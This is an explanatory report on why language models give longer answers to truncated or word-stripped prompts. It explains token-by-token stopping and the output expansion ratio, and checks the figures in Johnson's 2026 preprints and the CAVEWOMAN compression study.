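# Why language models write longer answers when their prompts are damaged or cut short

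## How a language model's answer gets its length

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that continues text. The user supplies a prompt, which may be a question, an order or a long document with a question at the end, and the model generates an answer. Companies that sell access to these models charge for the text of both the prompt and the answer. Shortening a prompt can therefore save money, but some models answer a cut or garbled prompt at much greater length than the whole one, and the extra output can cancel the saving. Johnson's *Compression Method Matters* (2026) reports changes in answer length ranging from a drop of almost half to 38-fold and 56-fold increases.

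After each word or so, a typical language model either stops or continues, so the length of its answer isn't fixed in advance. A damaged prompt can change how likely the model is to stop.

### Tokens and the choice to stop

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates byte-pair encoding, the usual way of making tokens, with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede", shortening the string from eight symbols to three. On a large body of English text, the same procedure starts with roughly a hundred distinct characters and builds a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. The most common words get a token each, and several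 paragraphs come to some hundreds of tokens.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. From the prompt and everything written so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks the most likely token or draws at random from the likely ones, and the program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The answer ends when the rule selects the end-of-text token (EOS in the papers), which stands for no text. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes it as "just another candidate token", selected by the same mechanism as any word. The training data contain many finished answers, so this token becomes likely after the kind of sentence that ends one, such as a summary.

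Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat an answer's length N as a random stopping time, the first step at which the model picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS). They prove that choosing among all tokens at once is equivalent to first choosing whether to stop and then, if the answer continues, choosing the next token.

Suppose, as a simplification not taken from the paper, that the probability of stopping, h, is the same at every step. The probability that the answer ends at exactly step n is then (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹ × h, and the average length is 1/h. Answers average 20 tokens when h is 5 percent and 200 when it is 0.5 percent. In real answers h varies, since a model rarely stops in the middle of a sentence, but the example shows how a small change in h can multiply the length if it recurs at every step.

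Cheng and colleagues stress that each token's probability depends on all the text so far, so early tokens also affect an answer's length. An answer that opens with bare code can end where the code ends, while one that opens by announcing several possible readings of the request still has to cover them all.

Some language models don't write token by token. DiffusionGemma, for example, starts from noise and refines all the positions of an answer together, and it settles the length almost at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first pass, the model had not yet settled on the words, but it already put nearly all its probability on blank padding at every position beyond 55. The final answer was 50 tokens long. The rest of the discussion concerns token-by-token models, which still dominate.

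An answer can also end because it reaches a limit. Developers who call a model from their own software can set an output cap, the maximum number of tokens that a request may generate. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of documentation for Claude, lists the label "end_turn" for an answer that finished naturally and "max_tokens" for one that the cap cut off. A separate label covers answers that fill the model's context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once. If an answer stops at a cap of 1,000 tokens, its measured length is only the minimum that the model would have written without the cap.

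### What moves the stopping point

The length of an answer depends partly on the task. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave factual questions from five collections to 12 models, most of them now well out of date. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 142 tokens for questions from Google searches and 23 for questions about tweets.

A model's training affects length at least as much. On the same questions from the Bing search engine, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers averaged 40 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's 683 and Phi-3-mini's 1,620. Poddar and colleagues did not count every model's tokens with the same tool, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference in counting could hardly explain a factor of forty. They also cut off the open models' answers at about 2,000 tokens, probably before many of Phi-3-mini's were finished. Cheng and colleagues note that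 models often answer briefly after their first round of training, and that later training to follow instructions makes their answers longer.

Explicit instructions about length work, though imperfectly. In tests by Poddar and colleagues, the sentence "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened answers by about 60 percent on average, and "Answer briefly" by about 38 percent. A company can also put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of whatever the user types. The model conditions on this text too, so an instruction to be concise affects every choice between stopping and continuing. Some models also have a length setting, such as the "verbosity" control on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which OpenAI says influences the level of detail but sets no hard limit.

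An unusual prompt layout can shorten an answer rather than lengthen it. Anthropic warns developers that Claude may return empty answers, two or three tokens long, when they insert text after each result from an outside tool. The conversation then shows the user speaking after every tool result, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn.

Reasoning models produce more text than their visible answers contain, because they first generate reasoning tokens, in which they work on the problem. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers versions up to GPT-6.2 Astra, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Developers do not see them in the response, but OpenAI bills them as output and counts them toward the output cap. A request can therefore reach the cap before any visible text appears, and the customer is still charged. Reasoning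 can make up most of the output even on easy questions. When Poddar and colleagues gave the Google questions to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, its output averaged 760 tokens, 73 percent of them reasoning, while the reference answers averaged 27 tokens.

### The output expansion ratio

The output expansion ratio measures how damage to a prompt changes the length of the answer. It is the number of output tokens a model writes for the damaged prompt divided by the number it writes for the intact one. If a model writes 20 tokens for the intact prompt and 200 for the damaged one, the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means a shorter answer. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3 Haiku's average answer fell from 124.6 words to 121.8 on compressed prompts, a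 ratio of 0.98 (in words rather than tokens).

A large ratio can come from a small amount of added text. An answer that grows from 20 to 200 tokens has a ratio of 10 but gains only 180 tokens, perhaps a long paragraph. If an answer of 1,000 tokens grows by the same 180, the ratio is only 1.18, though the customer pays for as many extra tokens. The largest ratios should therefore occur where the intact answer is very short, and Johnson's 38-fold figure does start from an average of 21 tokens. A cap on answer length limits the ratio. If the intact answer is 20 tokens and the cap is 1,000, the ratio cannot exceed 50, however long the model would have continued.

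For reasoning models, the ratio also depends on which tokens are counted. If the visible answer has 100 tokens both times but the hidden reasoning grows from 400 tokens to 1,400, the ratio is 1 for the visible text and 1,500/500 = 3 for the billed output.

This report is about how damaging a prompt changes the length of the answer, which is different from general wordiness. Poddar and colleagues studied wordiness with intact prompts and found that the core answer made up only about 42 percent of the text in the responses they annotated. Additional information made up some 21 percent and irrelevant material about 18 percent, and the rest was explanations, repetition and pleasantries. They also compared the length of each model's answers with that of reference answers, usually written by a person. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the Bing questions were 5.6 times too long. The same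 model could still have an output expansion ratio of exactly 1 if its answers were just as long when the prompt was damaged. Measuring the effect of damage requires answers from the same model to both the intact and the damaged prompt.

### Kinds of damage

The basic measure of how much text a prompt has lost is the retention ratio, r, the fraction of the prompt that remains. Papers have no common convention for reporting it. When 30 percent of a prompt remains (r = 0.3), Zhang and colleagues report the share removed, a "compression ratio" of 0.7, while other authors would call it compression by a factor of 3.3.

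Truncation keeps one part of the prompt, usually the beginning, and drops the rest. Johnson gives an example from MBPP, a collection of simple Python exercises. The prompt begins with a request for a Python function that solves a task and an instruction to provide only the code. The task, "Write a function to add two numbers", comes next, followed by the marker "Code:". The full prompt has 21 words, and keeping the first 30 percent leaves six: "Write a Python function to solve". The shortened prompt still specifies a Python function, but not what the function should do.

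Word removal deletes words throughout the prompt. The words can be chosen at random, as in the baseline that Zhang and colleagues use, or by a rule of thumb, such as dropping articles and other small words. Adeyemi (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, calls the resulting telegraphic prose "caveman style".

In learned compression, a second, smaller model chooses which words of a prompt to keep. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a well-known example, *LLMLingua-2*. They first had GPT-4 shorten meeting transcripts in chunks of at most 512 tokens, instructing it to delete unimportant words without reordering, rewording or adding any. They then matched each shortened chunk against its original to label every original word "keep" or "discard". After removing the examples in which GPT-4's output departed most from the original wording or the matching had worked least well, they trained a small model to predict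 the labels.

To compress a new prompt of N words at retention ratio r (τ in the paper), LLMLingua-2 uses its small model to estimate the probability that each word is worth keeping, given the words on both sides of it. It then keeps the r × N words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. The selection does not depend on the question the prompt is meant to answer.

Careful selection can work very well. On questions about meetings, Pan and colleagues cut the average prompt from 3,003 tokens to 970, and GPT-3.5-turbo's score for exact answers fell only from 87.8 to 86.9 percent. The retention ratio was 0.32, almost the same as in the Python example, where the entire task was lost. So r measures how much text has been removed but is a poor guide to how much harm that does. Careful selection can also remove necessary facts. One compressed transcript that Pan and colleagues print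 still mentions three resolutions but includes only two of the three programmes they concern.

A prompt can also be defective without looking damaged. It has a missing premise if it omits a fact that the answer needs. For example, a question might ask when a train arrives and give the departure time and the distance but not the speed. Every sentence is complete, and nobody need have deleted anything. Added noise, such as typing errors or irrelevant passages, leaves the necessary facts in place but makes them harder to pick out. The retention ratio is of little use in either case, and a noisy prompt may well be longer than the clean one.

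Some of this damage is deliberate. Long prompts are expensive and take more computing time, which is why Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues study compression. Adeyemi notes that people widely promote caveman style as a way to cut costs. Other prompts are cut to fit a model's context limit. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* page mentions conversations that exceed a model's maximum, using an old limit of 4,097 tokens as the example. Limits have risen a great deal since, but some text must still be removed when a conversation exceeds them.

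Other damage is accidental. A program may send its template before the document has been inserted, or cut every input at a fixed number of characters. People may also type carelessly or forget to include information the model lacks. Truncation can happen in any of these ways, because keeping only the first part of a text is the easiest thing to program and the easiest mistake to overlook. Truncation also causes the largest reported increases in answer length.

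## Truncated prompts and the largest reported increases

The 38-fold and 56-fold increases both come from two preprints (papers released without peer review) that Warren Johnson of Plexor Labs published in March 2026. For the earlier one, which is mainly about energy use, Johnson sent questions from five benchmarks (standard test sets with fixed scoring methods) to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Chat. He sent the prompts either whole or cut to their first 70, 50 or 30 percent, and reports 28,421 successful calls.

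DeepSeek-Chat's answers averaged 21 tokens on whole prompts and 798 at a retention ratio of r = 0.3. GPT-4o-mini's answers to whole prompts were almost the same length as DeepSeek-Chat's, but its averages stayed between 20 and 39 tokens at every retention ratio. The detailed comparison covers only these two models and leaves out Claude.

Johnson later reported that 74 percent of these DeepSeek answers hit the output cap of 1,024 tokens. Since the overall average was 798 tokens, the other 26 percent must have averaged only about 156, so the overall average doesn't describe a typical answer.

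### The follow-up on three benchmarks

Johnson's second preprint, *Compression Method Matters*, began as an attempt to reproduce this result. It replaces Claude with Mistral-Large and uses three benchmarks. MBPP and HumanEval consist of tasks that require writing short Python functions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. For every combination of model, benchmark and retention ratio, Johnson sent 50 prompts three times each, for a total of 5,400 calls. He set the models to pick the most likely token at every step, so the repeats mainly check that the answers are stable. As he notes, each combination effectively has 50 observations rather than 150.

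The cap was again 1,024 tokens, and Johnson again truncated prompts by keeping only their first words. These are his average answer lengths, in tokens, with the output expansion ratio at r = 0.3 in the last column:

| Model | Benchmark | Whole prompt | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | MBPP | 18.1 | 45.2 | 298.4 | 1,020.4 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | HumanEval | 25.0 | 38.1 | 84.2 | 131.0 | 5.2 |
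| DeepSeek-Chat | GSM8K | 59.9 | 112.4 | 312.1 | 684.4 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-Large | MBPP | 35.8 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 168.4 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-Large | HumanEval | 38.4 | 52.8 | 102.8 | 162.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-Large | GSM8K | 49.4 | 72.4 | 148.0 | 265.5 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MBPP | 22.4 | 24.2 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval | 28.6 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 33.3 | 37.2 | 50.6 | 70.2 | 2.1 |

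In every row, answers get longer as more of the prompt is cut. With the three benchmarks weighted equally, DeepSeek's average answer grows from 34.3 to 611.9 tokens, a ratio of 17.8. The ratio is 4.8 for Mistral-Large and 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini. These are ratios of average lengths. Averaging DeepSeek's three benchmark ratios instead would give about 24, because the MBPP ratio would then count for more.

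The 56-fold figure is about as high as this experiment could have produced. Answers were capped at 1,024 tokens and averaged 18.1 for the whole prompt, so the ratio could not exceed 56.6. Johnson estimates that it might pass 100 without the cap, but that is an extrapolation from a statistical model. In the measured results, DeepSeek wrote at least 1,000 more tokens on average than for the whole prompt.

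Johnson concludes that the structure of the prompt, rather than the provider alone, mainly determines how much an answer grows. His table only partly supports this. DeepSeek's ratio varies about elevenfold between benchmarks, but on the same MBPP prompts it is 33 times GPT-4o-mini's. For GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Large, the benchmark makes little difference, and MBPP isn't the worst of the three. If these numbers are right, prompt structure mattered greatly to one model and slightly to the other two. Johnson ends by calling the choice of model the "dominant lever" for anyone who needs to compress prompts safely, which fits the table better. He offers some untested conjectures about why DeepSeek is so sensitive.

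Deep compression does not always have this effect. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) reports an average increase of only 1.03-fold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at r = 0.2, on instructions from a working system.

### What the cut removes

Johnson's explanation starts from where each benchmark puts the task. His MBPP prompts all follow one template, shown here with the words numbered:

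| Part | Words | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1–8 | Write a Python function to solve this task. |
| Restriction | 9–12 | Only provide the code. |
| Task | 13–20 | Task: Write a function to add two numbers. |
| Marker | 21 | Code: |

At r = 0.3 only the first six words of the prompt remain, so the model sees neither the task nor the instruction to return only code. According to Johnson, DeepSeek responds with elaborate template code and explanations, which he considers expected behaviour for a model with incomplete information.

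HumanEval prompts begin with code. One of them opens with this line:

`def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:`

This function signature gives the function's name, its inputs (a list of numbers and a threshold) and its output (true or false). An English description follows, but a programmer could guess from the signature alone that the function should check whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Losing the end of this prompt therefore does much less harm than losing the end of the MBPP prompt.

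Some separate evidence suggests that function signatures matter, though it concerns correctness rather than length. In *The Perplexity Paradox*, Johnson (2026) put signatures, which are only a few words each, back into compressed prompts, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 5.3 to 39.3 percent. The rate of "NameError" failures fell from 86.1 to 6.1 percent. Python raises this error when a program uses an undefined name, as happens when a test calls a function that the model has named something else.

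To turn this idea into a number, Johnson defines instruction survival, the weighted share of a prompt's essential parts that remains after compression. He divides the prompt into segments and gives each a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. Each segment also gets a survival value ψ, the probability that compression keeps all its tokens. Instruction survival, Ψ, is the sum

Ψ = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + w₃ψ₃ + …

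Truncation involves no chance, so ψ is either 1 or 0. Truncating a prompt of n tokens keeps the first rn tokens, rounded down. A segment scores 1 if its last token is kept and 0 if it isn't, even if some of its earlier tokens are kept.

For MBPP, Johnson takes an average prompt of 30 tokens, of which nine remain at r = 0.3. He places the opening at tokens 1 to 8 with a weight of 0.15, the task at tokens 9 to 20 with 0.70, and the marker at tokens 21 to 23 with 0.15. Only the opening survives, so

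Ψ = 0.15 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.15.

For HumanEval, he weights the signature at 0.72 and the description at 0.28. He counts the signature as surviving and the description as lost, so Ψ = 0.72. For GSM8K, he reports Ψ = 0.41 without showing the calculation.

Johnson acknowledges that the weights are assumptions and that he never measured how much each segment matters to a model. He argues that the comparison holds for any reasonable weights because truncation destroys the MBPP task entirely. That supports the low score for MBPP, but the high score for HumanEval conflicts with his own token counts. He says that the signature takes up the first 12 tokens and that truncation keeps ten. (Thirty percent of 33 is 9.9, so rounding down would leave nine.) The signature therefore doesn't survive under his all-or-nothing rule, and Ψ is 0 rather than 0.72. HumanEval would then score below MBPP,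 the reverse of what he needs.

An appendix to the paper describes truncation as keeping "most of the signature", which amounts to partial credit. If partial credit applied throughout, HumanEval would score about 0.60 and MBPP about 0.21, which would restore the order. Partial credit also seems a more sensible way to score prompts, but the paper defines the score differently.

### The threshold model

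Johnson next connects instruction survival to the length of the answer. He proposes that length grows gradually as long as enough of the instructions survive, and that below some threshold, τ, the model tends to write until it hits the cap. In symbols, the expected number of output tokens is

T₀ + α(1 − Ψ) if Ψ is at least τ, and

T_max × β if Ψ is below τ.

T₀ is the length of the answer to the full prompt, and α sets how quickly the answer grows as instructions are lost. T_max is the maximum answer length, and β is the probability of reaching it. Johnson estimates τ at about 0.35 from the DeepSeek results at r = 0.3. MBPP is below that value, and GSM8K and HumanEval are above it.

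His own numbers fit this model poorly. To match HumanEval's rise from 25 to 131 tokens at Ψ = 0.72, α has to be about 379. The same α predicts about 283 tokens for GSM8K, where DeepSeek averaged 684. GSM8K should also be on the gradual side of the threshold, yet 45 percent of its answers hit the cap.

The formula for the other side is also inaccurate. With 74 percent of MBPP answers at the cap, it predicts 0.74 × 1,024, or about 758 tokens, well below the reported 1,020. It omits the tokens from the other 26 percent of answers.

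A more basic difficulty is that prompts with the same score can get very different answers. At r = 0.5, truncation keeps 15 tokens of an MBPP prompt. The task runs to token 20, so Ψ is still 0.15, as it is at r = 0.3. Yet DeepSeek averaged 298 tokens at one ratio and 1,020 at the other. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 39 tokens at r = 0.3, with the same score. Johnson's model could account for the difference between language models only with separate values of α, β or τ for each, which Johnson doesn't supply.

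Instruction survival puts the three benchmarks in the right order for DeepSeek, but this is a weak test because there are only three benchmarks and Johnson chose the weights by hand. The idea behind the score is that an answer is more likely to run on when the prompt no longer contains the task. That idea doesn't depend on the threshold or the formula. A better, more direct test would delete the words that state the task from some prompts and the same number of unimportant words from others.

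### A pilot in which the answers became shorter

Before the main study, Johnson ran a pilot with ten HumanEval prompts and found the opposite effect. DeepSeek's answers shrank from an average of 123 tokens on whole prompts to 68 at r = 0.3, a ratio of 0.55.

In the introduction to *Compression Method Matters*, Johnson writes that chance cannot explain the gap between this result and the earlier 38-fold increase. He attributes the gap to the choice of benchmarks, since the earlier sample was 73 percent MBPP and 27 percent HumanEval. Weighting the follow-up's DeepSeek averages in those proportions gives about 20 tokens for whole prompts and 780 for truncated ones, a ratio of 39, which is close to the earlier figure.

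The proportions themselves are in some doubt, however. In the energy preprint, Johnson lists five benchmarks, including GSM8K, one of harder mathematics problems and one of science questions. By his problem counts, MBPP would make up 43 percent of the total. He may have drawn the 38-fold figure from only part of that material, but the two descriptions don't match as they stand.

The choice of benchmark can't explain the pilot's result, because the main study also used HumanEval, with the same model and the same cut, and there the answers grew 5.2-fold. Later in the paper, Johnson gives three reasons for the reversal. The pilot had a cap of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024, its system prompt drew out longer answers to whole prompts, and ten prompts are too few when lengths vary so much. With the third reason, he attributes the reversal partly to chance, which he had ruled out in the introduction.

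A higher cap leaves room for longer answers, so it probably didn't make them shorter. The system prompt is a more likely explanation. If it raised the whole-prompt answers from 25 tokens to 123 and changed nothing else, the ratio would fall from 5.2 to 131/123, or 1.07. The ratio fell further, to 0.55, because the answers to truncated prompts also dropped by about half, from 131 tokens to 68. The system prompt may have caused that too, or the ten prompts may have been unusual.

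Johnson kept the system prompt fixed in the main study, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference it caused. The pilot does show that the same model, given prompts from the same benchmark with the same fraction removed, can write either more or less than usual. Johnson's ratios may therefore not apply to a company that uses its own system prompt, and even the direction of the change may differ.

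### Correct answers to missing questions

Johnson marked the answers for correctness as well as measuring them, by running the programs against the benchmark's tests. His pass rates for MBPP in the follow-up, in percent, are hard to believe:

| Model | Whole prompt | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 56 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large | 62 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 82 | 78 | 75 |

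At r = 0.3, the prompts no longer contain the task. Every MBPP prompt in the template opens with the same twelve words followed by "Task:", so a prompt would need at least 47 words to keep even the first word of the task. Johnson gives the average length as 30.1 tokens, with a standard deviation of less than one. Truncation therefore leaves only eight or nine tokens of the opening, which are the same for practically every prompt.

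GPT-4o-mini would therefore have received fifty copies of one or two fragments. Since Johnson set it to choose the most likely token each time, it should have given much the same answer to all of them, and a single function can't pass the tests for three-quarters of a varied set of tasks. The model also couldn't have recognised the problems from its training data, because nothing in the fragments distinguishes one problem from another. Mistral-Large's 30 percent is hard to explain for the same reasons, and only DeepSeek's 2 percent looks like the result you would expect when the task is missing.

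Because of this inconsistency, the follow-up can't settle the comparison of lengths either. If GPT-4o-mini did pass 75 percent of the tests, it must have had the tasks in some form, so its short answers don't show how it behaves when the task is missing. If it didn't, the table contains a serious error. The energy preprint gives some separate support for short answers from GPT-4o-mini, since the model's average lengths stayed below 40 tokens while hardly any of its answers passed.

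The identical fragments also weaken the evidence for the 56-fold increase. Johnson gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.2 to 64.6 for that ratio, as if it came from fifty different prompts, but only a few were distinct at r = 0.3. The figure reflects how DeepSeek responds to prompts like "Write a Python function to solve this task", and the model might respond differently to other unfinished requests.

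### Pass rates and prompt lengths across the preprints

Johnson's other preprints report far lower pass rates than the follow-up. In the energy preprint, 26.0 percent of all answers passed with whole prompts, 1.5 percent at r = 0.7, 0.1 percent at r = 0.5 and 0.2 percent at r = 0.3. The follow-up has no pass rate below 32 percent at r = 0.7 for any model on any benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate across all retention ratios was about 7 percent in the energy preprint, while its lowest in the follow-up was 69 percent. The two studies used overlapping but slightly different benchmarks, and Johnson says he truncated prompts the same way in both.

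In *The Perplexity Paradox*, Johnson reports another set of MBPP pass rates, 54.6 percent for whole prompts and 3.6 percent at r = 0.3. His plan for that experiment names three models, including GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini had supplied a third of the answers and passed 75 percent of the time, it alone would have raised the combined rate to at least 25 percent. The compression method may have differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but 3.6 percent is much closer to what one would expect when most of a short prompt is missing.

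The three preprints also report different prompt lengths. The average MBPP prompt has 30 tokens in the follow-up, about 100 in *The Perplexity Paradox* and 120 in the energy preprint. For HumanEval the figures are 33, about 200 and 180. Keeping 30% of a 120-token prompt leaves 36 tokens, enough to get past the opening of the template and well into whatever follows. The example in which the entire task disappears fits the follow-up's short prompts. If the energy preprint's prompts averaged 120 tokens, that example may not describe what happened to them, and the 38-fold increase would need another explanation.

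The number of trials is also unclear. Johnson labels the energy preprint's table of pass rates as covering 28,421 trials, but the table's four rows add up to 15,993.

### Impossible standard deviations

Some of the follow-up's statistics contradict each other. For DeepSeek on MBPP at r = 0.3, Johnson reports an average of 1,020.4 tokens under a cap of 1,024, with a standard deviation of 98.7. Because the average is only 3.6 tokens below the cap, the standard deviation can be at most the square root of 3.6 × 1,020.4, or about 61. It would be that high only if every answer had either 0 or 1,024 tokens.

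The share of answers at the cap is also odd, though not impossible. If 74 percent reached 1,024 tokens, the other 26 percent must have averaged about 1,010, just 14 tokens short of the cap, for the overall average to be right. Johnson gives the same 74 percent share for the energy preprint's DeepSeek answers, which averaged 798 tokens.

Elsewhere in the table, the standard deviations are too small. For Mistral-Large on GSM8K at r = 0.3, the average is 265.5 tokens, and 18 percent of answers hit the cap. Those answers are 758.5 tokens above the average, so the rest must average about 166 tokens below it. This makes the standard deviation at least 355, but the printed value is 78.4.

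All 14 combinations for which Johnson reports any answers at the cap fail one of the same two checks. The standard deviation is too large in the first case above and too small in the other thirteen. Rounding can't explain gaps this large. In each case, at least one of the average, the share at the cap and the standard deviation must be wrong, but readers can't tell which from the paper.

The combined ratios of 17.8, 4.8 and 1.9 are calculated correctly from the separate benchmark results, but this can't show that the averages match what the models wrote.

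The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight. It is still plausible that DeepSeek-Chat wrote hundreds of extra tokens when truncation removed the task from a short prompt, since Johnson reports a large increase in both studies. But Johnson used the same method in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Data, interests and replication

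The raw answers would settle most of these questions. Johnson links to a public GitHub repository in *Compression Method Matters*, but his data statement for that paper covers only the energy measurements, which come from a separate experiment with a small model on rented hardware, and the code used to analyse them. It doesn't mention the 5,400 answers behind the ratios. For the energy preprint, Johnson says the same repository holds all of that preprint's scripts and benchmark data.

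Johnson is the sole author of both preprints. In the follow-up, he declares no current financial competing interests but notes that related methods may inform future commercial products. In the energy preprint, he describes Plexor Labs as a non-commercial research group. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, he says that he built the Plexor API Gateway, a service that passes more than 100,000 requests a month to models from different companies, and that he has four patents pending on prompt compression methods. The follow-up's declaration doesn't mention the patents.

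None of this shows that the results are biased. He is also developing a method that adapts compression to the task, and evidence that crude truncation backfires makes such a method look more useful, even though reporting failures of compression might seem to count against his interests.

Johnson's funding request on Manifund also contains discrepancies. He counts more than 4,800 trials for his whole research programme, although the energy preprint alone reports 28,421. He also writes that DeepSeek "remains stable on HumanEval", but in the follow-up its answers on that benchmark grow more than fivefold.

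An independent replication would help more than further checks of the published tables. The GitHub user Hybos (2026) announced a "lightweight replication" of the energy preprint in *Compression Energy Paradox*, a note last active on 28 April 2026. Hybos says anyone can reproduce the work in an afternoon with about 15 euros' worth of API credits. The announcement isn't itself evidence for Johnson's figures, and every length and ratio given here for truncation still comes from him.

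Anyone repeating the experiment also needs to record which model they tested. "DeepSeek-Chat" is the name of a hosted service, and a company can replace the model behind such a name without changing the name. Johnson identifies his version by its size, 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but several versions of a model can have the same size. In the energy study, Johnson found that answer quality fell by about 27 percent from the beginning of the run to the end, and he suggests that updates to the services or the order of the questions might be responsible. If someone repeated the test under the same name and found no increase, Johnson's measurements could be wrong, or DeepSeek could simply have replaced the model.

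## Smaller effects from word removal and in a production trial

Truncation can remove the entire task from a prompt, as in Johnson's MBPP example. Deleting words throughout a prompt usually leaves part of the task readable, and the effect on answer length is much smaller. In the studies that measured it, average answers ranged from about 3 percent shorter to roughly 20 percent longer. Changing the output cap between conditions, for example, can easily distort differences this small.

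### Five levels of word removal

The broadest test is CAVEWOMAN, in which Adeyemi, with Ryan Rossi and Franck Dernoncourt of Adobe Research, gave 11,465 questions to eight models. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ), and three multiple-choice sets covering school science, common sense, and science and mathematics subjects. Four models are commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and the other four are smaller models that the team ran itself.

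A program labels each word of a question with its part of speech and deletes words according to their labels. The rules get stricter from L0, which keeps the whole question, to L4. The table shows the rules applied by hand to a lightly reworded version of the paper's example, so the program might treat a word or two differently.

| Level | Words kept | What the model receives | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
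| L0 | All | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast every morning and uses four every day to bake muffins for her friends. She sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 per egg. How much money does she make every day? | 45 |
| L1 | All except articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar small words | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs day. She eats three breakfast morning uses four day bake muffins her friends. She sells rest farmers' market $2 egg. How much money does she make day? | 32 |
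| L2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | Janet ducks lay 16 eggs day eats three breakfast morning uses four day bake muffins friends sells rest farmers market 2 egg money does make day | 26 |
| L3 | Nouns and numbers | Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning four day muffins friends rest farmers market 2 egg money day | 19 |
| L4 | The first 15 words of L3 | Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning four day muffins friends rest farmers market | 15 |

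At L1 a careful reader can still work out that Janet sells nine eggs for $18. By L3 the verbs are gone, and the reader has to guess who eats or sells what. At L4 the price is also gone, so the problem no longer has an answer.

### Extra output at the mildest level

Adeyemi reports the average changes from L0 to L1 for the four commercial models. The last two columns are estimates that don't appear in the paper.

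| Model | Change in input tokens | Change in output tokens | Change in cost | Output on whole questions (estimate) | Output expansion ratio (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −15.3 | +0.1 | −2.6% | 120 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | −15.3 | +18.0 | +15.4% | 93 | 1.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.7 | +9.9 | +3.1% | 198 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −15.7 | +12.9 | +5.1% | 171 | 1.08 |

The estimates are calculated backwards from prices. For GPT-5.4, Adeyemi uses $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Over a million questions, the shorter prompts save about $19 and the longer answers add $180, a net increase of $161. If that is 15.4 percent of the original cost, the original cost was about $1,045. Prompts of just under 100 tokens account for about $120 of this, and the remaining $925 pays for about 93 output tokens per question. The added $180 pays for 18 more,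 which makes the answers about 1.19 times as long.

The abstract says that compressing prompts raises cost by about 15 percent, averaged over the five benchmarks. That is the figure for GPT-5.4, which had the largest increase of the four models. The average increase across all four was about 5 percent. The paper's conclusion is more accurate, saying that cost rises by "up to" about 15 percent. The abstract also calls prompt compression a "strict lose-lose", although compression made GPT-4o slightly cheaper.

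Some of the five benchmarks changed more than the average. On the worst one, cost rose 1.8-fold at L1 and about 2.7-fold at a deeper level. The prompts had shrunk, so output must have grown by an even larger factor than cost. Output was capped at 200 tokens at L2 and 150 at L3, so a 2.7-fold increase is possible only if the answers to whole questions averaged fewer than about 75 tokens. The largest ratios must therefore occur where those original answers were short, as in Johnson's results.

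Adeyemi attributes the longer answers to models compensating for what the prompt has lost. The experiment shows that output grew but doesn't test why. Some of GPT-5.4's 18 extra tokens may be hidden reasoning rather than visible text.

The appendix leaves some doubt about which models the team tested. It lists `gpt-5-2025-08-07` as the version behind the GPT-5.4 results, a name that points to the original GPT-5 of August 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it lists `claude-sonnet-4-6-20250929`, which carries the same date as the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Johnson and Lee used in their production trial. These may be typing errors, or the team may have tested older models than the ones it named.

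### The falling output cap

The deeper levels say little about length, because Adeyemi lowered the output cap along with the number of words in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the common-sense questions illustrate the problem:

| Level | Output cap | Average output | Ratio to L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 400 | 170.3 | 1.00 |
| L1 | 300 | 192.4 | 1.13 |
| L2 | 200 | 180.9 | 1.06 |
| L3 | 150 | 146.7 | 0.86 |
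| L4 | 20 | 20.0 | 0.12 |

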